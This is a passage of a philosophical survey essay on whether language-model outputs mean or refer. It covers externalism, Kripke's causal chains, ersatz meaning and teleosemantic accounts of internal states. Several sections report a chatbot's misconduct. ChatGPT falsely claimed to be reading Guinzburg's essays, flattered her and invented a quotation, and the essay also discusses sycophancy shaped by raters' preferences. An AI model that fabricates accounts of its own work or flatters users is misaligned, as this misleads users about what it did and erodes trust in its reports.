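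In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested whether such differences correspond to differences in meaning. They gave models pairs of sentences like "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", measured the distance between the two vectors for "lamb", and compared these distances with people's ratings of how closely related the two uses were. In the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the distances accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings. In the best model, which had 6.9 billion, they accounted for about 60 per cent, close to the human benchmark of 64. They also found components, called attention heads, that bring information from "marinated" or "friendly" into the vector for "lamb". Disabling these heads made the models, especially the smallest, worse at separating the senses.

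Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested whether differences between an ambiguous word's vectors in two contexts affect what a model produces next. In each of three models, these vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. The researchers then inserted the vector from one context while the model was processing the other. For words with unrelated meanings, after a swap in the middle layers, the model's ten most likely next tokens agreed 66 to 79 per cent with those for the context the vector came from. Agreement was about 95 per cent in the late layers, but a high figure is expected there because a network computes its prediction from the last layer.

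The sentences in this study are also a weakness. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen". Because these models process only what comes before a word, the vector for "pen" can't reflect which kind of pen is meant. Rivière and Trott avoided this problem by using only nouns that follow the word that disambiguates them.

Neither of these experiments covered "bat", but *Is It JUST Semantics?* (Sheffield, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that models clearly separated its two senses when asked whether two sentences used the word in the same way. They did much worse with the finer senses of "just", as in "Fido is just a dog" and "This pumpkin bisque is just delicious!" The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

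The single-vector argument therefore fails. Models have states that differ with the sense of a word, and some evidence suggests that these states affect what comes next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention, but the experiments cover only words that a model reads. When a model writes "bat", the word depends on the model's state just before it appears, and none of these studies tested whether that state already favours the animal. If the model has no earlier context and begins with "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be nothing to favour either sense. A state can also separate the two senses without being about bats, just as a reader of the invented dictionary could tell "morp" from "tiv" without knowing that one means horse and the other stripe.

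### Prediction and chance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any intention is to predict one. Their example is the question of how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita would remember that the F train stops near both, while a model, they say, has no memories of either place and only continues a sequence. But what training rewards doesn't determine what a network ends up representing. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may still come to track the pieces on the board. Their description of fine-tuning as more prediction on specialised data is also incomplete, since much fine-tuning rewards whole answers for being correct or for pleasing people.

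Stone and Stojnić have a better argument that chatbots lack communicative intentions, although they think that the outputs are meaningful. A speaker who intends to convey something looks for words that convey it, but a chatbot's training scores texts and may favour certain words whatever they convey. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. A sycophantic chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, simply because people like to hear "yes". This is a reason to doubt that chatbots have intentions in Grice's demanding sense. It gives much less reason to doubt that they have implicit intentions, which require only that the right sort of internal state leads to the words.

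The last reason is that software chooses each token partly at random. Sita may hesitate between several ways of giving directions, but they all mean the same thing, whereas a model's possible answers can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.45. It would be odd to say that the model intended to answer "Yes" before the software picked it. But the argument applies only when incompatible answers are both fairly likely. A developer can also turn off the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token, which removes this reason for denying intentions to the model without changing the network.

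### Ersatz meaning

Philosophers who say that AI outputs are meaningless need to explain why the outputs seem so meaningful and how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader, Sita, can't help reading the sentence and thinking of either the animal or the sports bat. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, although she knows that nobody did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply through such pretence *ersatz* meaning, and they think that the outputs of language models have no other kind.

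The pretence can be useful. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly, it is sensible to read "bat" as the animal, because that makes the reply relevant and likely to be true. A user who took it to mean sports equipment would form a silly belief, but on this view she wouldn't have misunderstood the reply, because it had no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbot outputs then can't be testimony, which is what people rely on when they learn something by being told it. They leave open how people get knowledge from chatbots instead, though they themselves use ChatGPT as the source for the average height of five-year-old boys. A chatbot may be like a thermometer, which is a good source of knowledge about the temperature even though it doesn't assert anything. But this would make a chatbot's outputs different from the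 ant's trail. The trail gives Sita no reason to think that there is a bat in the window, while a good chatbot's answers about bats are mostly true if she reads them as ordinary English. Readers don't make this true by pretending. This is a reason to think that ordinary English is the right way to read a chatbot's outputs, and there is no such reason for the trail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that it is merely the most useful way, but they then need to explain why it is so useful.

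The view that AI outputs are meaningless also makes it awkward to criticize chatbots. When ChatGPT invented quotations from Amanda Guinzburg's essays, the obvious complaint was that what it said about them was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that its sentences, on the most natural interpretation, were false. Stone and Stojnić find this paraphrase cumbersome and worry that the reasoning behind it would imply that much human speech only seems meaningful too.

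The view that AI outputs are meaningless is easier to accept when a person adopts the words as their own. If a chatbot writes "She never let anyone eat alone" for a son's eulogy, the sentence means nothing on his screen, according to this view, but his intention makes it about his mother when he reads it out at the funeral. The view is harder to accept when nobody adopts the words. If a chatbot gives a traveller correct directions and she gets on the wrong train because she took "uptown" to mean "downtown", the view implies that she didn't misunderstand the directions, because they had no meaning to misunderstand.

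## Can a community's use of words give AI outputs their meaning?

The argument that AI outputs are meaningless assumes that meaning comes from whoever or whatever produced the words. Externalists, by contrast, hold that what words refer to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of their use. If they are right, a name in a chatbot's answer might refer to someone simply because people have long used it for that person.

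### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read just one sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he makes a mistake about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

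According to an older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker attaches to it. On that theory, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adds the case of Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. She can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive, and her questions are about Obama, even though her one belief about him is false and would be true of most people on earth. Koch acknowledges that defenders of the older theory can reply, for example by changing the kind of description that speakers are supposed to rely on.

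Saul Kripke proposed that speakers pass names on to each other. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who mention him to other people, until the name reaches someone who has never met him. Someone who hears of the physicist Richard Feynman this way can refer to him even if she couldn't tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, because a chain of uses connects her word to Feynman.

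Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that name kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam thought ordinary speakers rely on experts to settle which trees the word covers. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids.

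Internalists reject this approach and locate a word's meaning in the concept that an individual associates with it. Baggio and Murphy have written an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Internalists may be right that meaning involves more than reference, but they still need to explain why Luke's text is false.

### Inheriting a name from text

The usual argument from grounding is that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and nothing about the shape of a string connects it to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text also have histories. People wrote "Peano" to talk about Peano, and this could be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him, even if the model, like Luke, has no access to that history.

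The reply distinguishes whether a word refers to something from whether its user knows what it refers to. A reader of the invented dictionary couldn't tell whether "morp" meant a horse or a boat. But if a real community had used "morp" for horses, and the reader copied the word into a letter to one of its members, an externalist could say that the letter was about horses.

Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to such a community, though they don't claim to have a decisive answer. Chatbots take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways, which Mandelkern and Linzen count in their favour. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and transmits his replies.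 If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano.

The story is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person. When he sends the message "Get me out of here!", readers assume he wants to get out. Someone who thinks reference requires a mind can accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that a chatbot's "Peano" refers to anyone.

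Koch is more confident, and he assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. On Kripke's account, somebody first attaches a name to its bearer, usually by pointing or giving a description, and other people then pass the name on in a chain. A text-only model can't point at anyone, but the people who wrote its training text already used "Obama" as part of a chain leading back to him. Koch argues that training can extend such chains to the model. He makes the same argument about "water", "gold" and "tiger", and about social terms such as "money".

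Inheritance can't account for names that a model makes up. Stone and Stojnić discuss a test in which GPT-4 had to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe him. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the committee that oversaw the Terror and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name had no history, but it plausibly refers to Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić don't take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to refer to him, because they think the text would still be about Robespierre if a confused friend had written it with the politician Paul Barras in mind.

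### The aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke thought that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the condition to argue against Mandelkern and Linzen. They argue that if borrowing a name requires this intention, and models have no intentions, then a model can't borrow "Napoleon" however often the name appears in its training text.

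Kripke's example doesn't fully support his condition, though. The aardvark's owner intends to use the name differently, so her case shows only that such an intention can break the chain, not what happens when a speaker has no intention either way.

Koch uses this gap to argue that once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference as long as they don't intend to change it. He points out that people use familiar names more or less automatically, without intending each time to conform to other people's usage. He accepts that something has to ensure continuity when a name is first learned. In people, this is plausibly an intention to use the name as others do, whoever it refers to. In a model, he thinks the design ensures continuity, because developers build models to go on using words as they are used in the training text.

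Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that this strategy is "needlessly controversial". Green notes that models learn from the statistical distribution of words, which people don't appear to do, and that a model without senses can't describe a beach ball in front of it as red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that his claim is about what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. He argues that people's intentions matter because people are free to abandon a naming practice, whereas a model is not. He adds that a person who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

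These answers deal with Green's examples, but Koch's position has its own difficulty. Green proposes instead that anyone who produces a sentence in a way that is sensitive to its grammar uses its words with their ordinary meanings, even without knowing those meanings. Koch objects that this requires an intention to speak the language, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't the word "go". But if a model's design can replace the intention to borrow a name, it is hard to see why it couldn't also replace the intention to speak English.

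Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Kripke's condition could require at most an implicit intention to go along with the community's usage, since small children refer to people without any thoughts about linguistic communities. They leave open whether models can have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. In their version of the Peano story, the student defers to a web page's author because reading the page gave her a concept of Peano, and that concept now leads her to say "Peano". If she later gave the name to an aardvark, she would acquire a second concept. On this account, the objection depends on the claim that models have nothing like separate concepts for the two Napoleons, and the experiments on ambiguous words make that claim doubtful.

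Stone and Stojnić think that Kripke misdescribed the example, and that the aardvark's owner has coined a new name with the same spelling rather than given an old name a new reference, just as English has two words spelled "bat". They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. If they are right, the example doesn't show that using the emperor's name requires an intention, because the owner isn't using the emperor's name. But something must still determine which of the two names a speaker has produced.

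Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that millions of people are called Muhammad. They argue that if the name mostly referred to a famous boxer in the training text, a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. They assume that the model has only one vector for the name, but this is true only of its starting vector. Koch also allows that a chatbot could pick up a name's reference from a user's message and keep it only for that conversation. The eulogy depends on this kind of reference. The training text may well contain other women with the mother's name, but the chain that matters runs from her parents to her son and into his message.

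Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer another thought experiment against a related view, that outputs have derived meaning, somewhat as photocopies do. In it, the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns were the same, training would produce exactly the same model. They conclude that models are sensitive only to the patterns and not to the meanings behind them. An externalist can accept this and still say that the two models' words would refer to different things, as the word "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. The two sides disagree about whether a difference in meaning has to make a difference inside the system.

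### Revising the theory, or applying it as it stands

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) say that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to humans. In their example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, including the number 13,483 from a unit in the middle, but they don't help. The network's history is more informative. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With different training data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

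Cappelen and Dever take a theory designed for people and replace the features peculiar to people with something more general. Gareth Evans, for instance, thought that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, and by "information" he meant something like beliefs. Cappelen and Dever propose that an AI system can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. Koch suggests that the information a model associates with a name could be statistics about the words around it.

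Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that causes are everywhere, and that most effects don't represent their causes. This is a serious objection to the generalised theory. Evans could assume that a speaker's information represented something, because beliefs are already about things. The generalised theory replaces beliefs with statistics, so its defenders have to explain why those statistics represent Obama when a footprint doesn't represent a foot.

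Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever went much further in 2025, defending the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows, believes and wants things. Stone and Stojnić complain that this leaves unanswered the hardest question, which is what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

Stone and Stojnić prefer to drop the requirement of intentions for everyone. They rely on psychological models of speech, in which a concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, the activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry determines the word. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and a speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the entry a speaker selects determines which word she produces, and that the entry's history connects it to the occasion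 when someone coined the word. The word therefore has its ordinary meaning automatically.

They argue that training gives language models something similar. To predict the words near "racket", a model has to treat occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" differently from those near "din" and "banging". A model's words can have meaning without the model taking part in linguistic conventions, just as a chess program's moves can count as chess without the program intending to follow the rules.

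The chess comparison helps, but it leaves out that a program's moves count as chess partly because people built it to play chess. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names a model produces aren't connected to human chains of communication at all, and that its outputs get their meaning from its designers' intentions instead. Stone and Stojnić can reply that developers never decide what a given answer should convey, although they do intend the answers to be in English.

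Stone and Stojnić claim to apply the theory of human language as it stands, but the theory they apply is their own. They acknowledge that the dominant view makes intentions essential to meaning. On their reading, Cappelen and Dever (2025) attribute to chatbots the intentions that this view requires. Stone and Stojnić deny that words need such intentions to have meaning, even when people produce the words.

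### What Guinzburg's complaint presupposes

Stone and Stojnić's most accessible argument starts from complaints about chatbots. When Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT how it would know which of her essays were strongest, it replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "stunning". Later she asked whether it was really reading her work, and it replied that it was reading every word. As proof, it credited her with describing Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", a phrase she hadn't written.

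We naturally call these replies false, flattering and fabricated, and Stone and Stojnić argue that each description presupposes that the replies mean something. "I am actually reading them" can be false only if it expresses a claim. "Stunning" is flattery because of what the word means. A made-up quotation is a fabrication because the surrounding sentence attributes it to Guinzburg's essay. AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to match a user's preferences at the expense of accuracy, and identifying it requires first working out what the chatbot's sentences mean.

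This doesn't prove that the outputs have meaning, because a widespread practice can rest on a false assumption. But the case makes it hard to treat the meaning as something each reader supplies. If Guinzburg had decided to take "stunning" to mean "badly organised", ChatGPT would still have flattered her. Critics need a standard reading that doesn't depend on what one reader chooses to pretend, and the obvious candidate is the one English speakers share.

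### Using content that people have already grounded

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models exploit meaningful human text but argue that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. People can experience the world directly as well as consult texts. A model receives text that people have already connected to the world, and a person then interprets its output.

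They use this comparison to define hallucination. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. P<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set of propositions that an idealised person could get from reliable human texts in that situation, and P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set that a user gets from the model's output. The output is free of hallucination when

P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

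which means that the reliable texts support everything in it. A hallucination is any proposition in the output that they don't support. It can be true by luck, as "She never let anyone eat alone" might be. Conversely, a model that repeats an error from the reliable texts isn't hallucinating.

Ambiguous prompts make the standard stricter. A zoology student and a cricketer might both type "How heavy is a bat?" To be safe for both, the model would have to give only outputs that are in both of their sets, and there may be very few of these.

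The framework helps locate errors, but it can't settle whether outputs have meaning before anyone reads them, because it includes a user's interpretation in the model's route from the start. Stone and Stojnić would say that the conventions of English already connect the output to a proposition. A lack of direct experience of Peano doesn't distinguish the model from Luke, who has also encountered Peano only in a text, although Luke has experienced many other things.

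### Disagreements of fact and of wording

Whether models "solve" or "circumvent" the grounding problem is largely a matter of wording. Floridi and colleagues agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that any connection between a model's words and the world comes from the people who wrote its training text. Floridi had earlier required that a solution not rely on meanings the system didn't develop itself, which rules out inherited reference by definition, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer.

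The dispute over whether outputs are meaningless is about more than terminology. Suppose a chatbot answers that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Externalists who think its words refer will say the answer is false, however anyone interprets it. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a reader who took "Peano" to stand for Gödel would not have misunderstood the answer, and would end up with a true belief. They can still say that reinterpreting names in this way is a bad policy, because readers rarely know in advance which names a chatbot has got wrong and do best to read its outputs as ordinary English.

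These philosophers also disagree about what goes on inside the systems. Cappelen and Dever now attribute beliefs and desires to ChatGPT, while Koch assumes that models have no mental states. Stone and Stojnić's argument requires only that models have something that works like an entry in a mental dictionary. Koch's argument could succeed even if Cappelen and Dever are wrong about beliefs. Stone and Stojnić's argument would be much weaker if models don't select words in anything like the way it describes.

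Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist argument that models inherit reference, but points out that a chain of uses doesn't explain how a model uses a name in context. The word "Paris" has histories that connect it to a city in France and to another in Texas, but those histories don't explain how a model asked about hotels near the Louvre comes to write about the French city.

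## Can a model's internal states be about the world?

If a model asked about hotels near the Louvre writes "Paris", and one of its internal states represents the French city, that representation would help explain the choice of word. It would also give the word a source of meaning inside the model, in addition to its history in English. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of language models do represent things in the world. The published version of their paper, from February 2026, sets two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, and a selection process, such as evolution or training, must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

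Both conditions come from theories about brains. These theories try to explain how meaning arose in a world of things without it, such as rocks and lakes, so they can't start from beliefs, intentions or anything else that already has meaning.

### Why information isn't enough

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Some neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, carry information about edges in the same way, because an edge in front of the eyes normally activates them. But every effect carries information about its causes, so a theory that counted all such information as representation would imply that puddles represent rain.

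Information of this kind also can't be wrong. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine has a different cause from smoke from a fire, but it isn't an error. The neurons, however, can be wrong. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, a few notched shapes make people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew, and edge-detecting neurons may fire although there is no edge. If we judge by causes alone, the firing indicates "an edge or a drawing like this one", which is true every time. To call the firing an error, a theory needs some reason to say that the neurons are supposed to detect edges.

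Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the neurons' function by their history, as most theories of this type do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is pumping because only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, evolution kept edge-detecting neurons because they fired when there were edges, which helped animals find food. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and they misrepresent when they fire and there is no edge.

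A state can have this kind of function even if it is wrong most of the time. An animal that runs from many harmless shadows may live longer than one that overlooks a single predator. The first animal's alarm still represents predators, because the few times it was right explain why such animals have it.

### From the world to the weights

The condition about information is the easier one for a language model to meet. Chemists studied uranium and wrote about it, other people wrote about what they had read, and training adjusted the model's weights (its internal numbers) to fit the resulting text. If uranium had been harmless, people would have written about it differently, and the weights would have been different too. The model's states therefore carry some information about uranium, although nothing in the model has ever responded to uranium itself.

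Most people are in a similar position with enriched uranium. They have never been near it, but their worries about it are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the model as one more link in the chain by which people pass on what they know. They concede that the biological case differs substantially, because people get some of their representations through their own senses and a text-only model gets none that way.

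### Selection for true answers

The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. A prediction succeeds if it matches that token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning, which can reward a model for getting the facts right.

They illustrate this with a toy example in which judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, whatever its style. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Suppose some of the questions are about mushrooms, and one of the model's states differs between death caps and edible species. If this state helps the model produce preferred answers, training preserves or strengthens it. After enough training, the model has the state partly because it carries information about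 mushrooms. The state then has the function of tracking them, and it misrepresents if it leads the model to call a death cap edible.

On this account, a model's states can have content even if the model is unreliable. A hallucination can be a real error, like a neuron's response to an illusion, and not merely text that a reader would be wrong to believe. But the argument covers only subjects on which fine-tuning rewarded accuracy, so a model might have states that represent mushrooms but none that represent medieval law.

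In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since pretraining accounts for most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, and that some very simple animals have states with content. This is a good reply, but if pretraining had already built the state that tracks mushrooms, fine-tuning for accuracy doesn't explain how the state arose. Biology suggests that a later round of selection can still give an old structure a new function. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, and evolution later preserved and reshaped them for flight.

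Suppose a developer fills a new network with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. The two networks would behave identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one represents anything. The other has no history that would make some of its answers successes and others failures, though even brief fine-tuning would start to give it one. Few people find this conclusion intuitive, but it causes little trouble in practice, since an ordinary copy of a trained model owes its weights to training. If their theory is right, though, nobody could find out what a network's states are about by examining the network alone.

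### Could prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone sometimes gives a model's internal states content. Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. For example, a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game benefits from a state that tracks the pieces, and experiments suggest that such networks develop one. Games are a favourable case because fixed rules determine which moves are legal, whereas ordinary text has few such rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may be enough in limited domains.

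Using a game also weakens the argument, because the moves so far determine where every piece is, and the network receives all the moves. Text about Lisbon, by contrast, doesn't determine whether it is raining there. The example is good evidence that prediction can favour states that track more than the next token, but much weaker evidence that it can favour states about things the text leaves open.

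They also suggest that examples in a prompt could briefly give a state such a function. A user might list several colour words with their red, green and blue values, then ask for the values for "cyan". Whether the answer is right depends on the actual colour. But the weights don't change while the model answers, and a successful state doesn't persist after the conversation, so this is selection only in a loose sense.

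### Bodies and cameras

If these two conditions are right, a text-only model can refer to things, and a model with a camera and a robotic arm can fail to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory input and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

An early thought experiment involves brain implants whose recordings are called sensorigraphs. A network trained on sensorigraphs could generate new stretches of experience that nobody could tell from real ones, and it would have far more information about dogs than any text contains. Yet it would seem to be no better off than a language model that had only been pretrained.

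Their argument about board games makes this less clear. If predicting moves can favour states that track a board, predicting the sensory data of whole lives might favour states that track dogs. So the thought experiment doesn't show that the network's states would lack content, though it makes it plausible that abundant sensory data isn't what gives them content.

CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions. Matching was the only standard of success in its training, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states represent the things in the photographs. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the steps worked, so even if the robot dropped every cup it picked up, the state that leads the model to write "cup" would stay the same.

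Vision-language-action models are different because a robot's success can help determine which of their internal states persist. Systems such as RT-2, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π-series are made by training a model that already handles language, and usually images, to control a robot's movements. They are the best case for saying that a body can contribute to reference.

How good a case this is depends on how the model is trained. A model that learns by reproducing recorded movements is in much the same position as the sensorigraph network, because its training rewards movements that resemble someone else's successful ones. If training also corrects the model when its own grip fails, the cup helps determine which internal states remain.

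A body might also affect how much a state captures about a thing, even if the state can be about that thing without one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models without sensory grounding failed to match people on the sensory and movement-related features of concepts. A text-only model could have a state that is about lemons and still miss much of what people know from handling and tasting them.

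### Is the connection borrowed?

In May 2026, Cojocariu argued that this kind of theory works for animals but not for language models. The frog whose internal state is about flies also has to catch them, and it goes hungry if it strikes at shadows, so flies directly affect which frogs survive. In fine-tuning, the judge, not the model, compares the answer with what she knows about mushrooms. The model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model has no connection to the world of its own, only the one it gets through the judges.

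The thinness of the signal isn't a problem in itself, because the important thing is what the signal depends on. Frog evolution also involved no descriptions of flies, only some frogs having more offspring than others. If the judges are competent, the signal depends on facts about mushrooms.

Cojocariu's distinction between causal ancestry and causal coupling is harder to answer. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it switches off when the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire controls the model's state for "fire" now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a place where they would die without a suit. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and Cojocariu says it will do so until someone trains it on text from Mars.

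This underestimates current systems, which can use new information from a prompt or a connected sensor without retraining. A representation can be out of date and still be about something. A man who doesn't know that his old school has burned down still has beliefs about the school, though they are false. The theory also can't require live coupling for every representation, since people can think about Napoleon, who no longer affects their neurons the way the fly affects the frog's.

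Cojocariu could accept this and require coupling only at the foundations. That would bring him close to Harnad, who insists in *Vector Grounding?* on a core of directly grounded words. For example, a person who has never seen uranium has still seen metal and felt heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in effect that the foundations can be in other people, because a state can get its content from representations that already have some. The dispute is therefore about whether a system can inherit *all* its content. The uranium example can't settle this, since everyone who thinks about uranium has also encountered many other things directly.

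The disagreement is also partly about what "grounding" should mean. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them. For example, a child has rich experience with cats before she learns the word, and the word connects to that experience. He adds that no test of what a system says could distinguish real grounding from sufficient skill with language. If grounding consists in experience, he may well be right. But Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a state can be correct or incorrect about something, and they don't think that requires experience.

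### Thermostats and raters

If training can give a model's states content, a much simpler device might have it too. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the paper, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller to guide successful behaviour. Such a controller can keep an oven at a set temperature, for example, by measuring the error and correcting it. An ordinary thermostat raises the same worry, because its metal strip bends with the temperature and manufacturers use it for that reason.

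One reply is to accept that the metal strip has content. The strip can be wrong, for instance when someone puts a lamp next to it, so calling it a representation is at least less empty than saying that smoke represents fire. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer doesn't understand temperature, but Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that content implies understanding. But if a metal strip can have content, the discovery that a chatbot's states have it is less remarkable than it sounds.

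A thermostat seems to get its function from the people who make it. If the same is true of a fine-tuned model, the content of its states might be derived, meaning that the states have it only because people give it to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny this. They distinguish how a state got its content from whether it needs an interpreter to keep it. Pigeon breeders selected birds for finding their way home, but a bird's sense of where home is doesn't depend on a breeder interpreting it. In the same way, after fine-tuning, the model's state would track mushrooms even if everybody who trained it had died. Content that originates with people violates Taddeo and Floridi's rule that a system must develop its meanings itself, but Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to satisfy a less strict rule.

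The pigeon comparison is incomplete because breeders could look in the loft to see whether a bird had come home, whereas a judge comparing two answers often has only her own opinion to go by and may prefer the answer that agrees with her. The algorithm then favours states that track what judges believe or like to hear. This usually matches the facts, but when it doesn't, as with the judge who preferred to hear that ketchup is a smoothie, training rewards the model for giving the answer the judge prefers. The toy example avoids this problem by assuming that judges reward only truth.

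Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in frogs, whose detectors fire at small pellets as well as flies. It isn't obvious whether the detectors represent flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that demands for a perfectly determinate answer are misguided, because a theory of content should be judged by what it explains. That may be reasonable for frogs, but in chatbots the difference has consequences, since a state that tracks the facts and one that tracks a judge's opinions will lead to different answers whenever the judge is wrong. The argument is stronger where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass tests. But such tests mostly check how programs behave, not facts about other things, such as mushrooms.

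### Referential profiles

Selection might explain why a model's internal state is about Paris in France, but the model still has to activate that state when a user mentions the Louvre. Rhee argues that a person's use of "Paris" draws on a whole *referential profile* of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correcting mistakes, rather than on a single link between word and thing. Together these let people in a conversation settle on one city. We can't look for such a link in other people's minds, so we judge what they are referring to by how they use a word, answer questions about it and accept corrections.

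People's dealings with Paris left patterns in what they wrote, and training turned these patterns into relations among numbers in a language model, though the model has no memories of the city. Rhee thinks these relations are spread across many weights and may overlap with those for other things. The word "Louvre" in a prompt strengthens the parts associated with Paris, France, and suppresses those associated with Paris, Texas. He describes the result as derivative reference that depends on language, and he doesn't think models refer in the way people do.

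But a profile can't determine reference by itself. Nearly everything in Luke's profile of Peano was true of Gödel, yet his word still referred to Peano. A profile that fits the wrong person perfectly is a mistake only if something else has already determined whom it is about. Rhee keeps the historical chain to determine this, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would add a history of selection.

### Which part has the content, and is it ours?

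Many systems now combine a language model with a search engine, stored notes and programs that carry out tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. It could be the model, a planning component, the state of the whole system at one moment, or a process that extends over many steps. Suppose an office assistant saves a note that a client prefers mornings, and later consults it to book a meeting. Training shaped the model's weights before the office had this client, while the note is new and has no history of selection. It begins to acquire such a history if the client complains and the assistant corrects it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content in different ways. That seems right in this case, though nobody has yet worked out the details.

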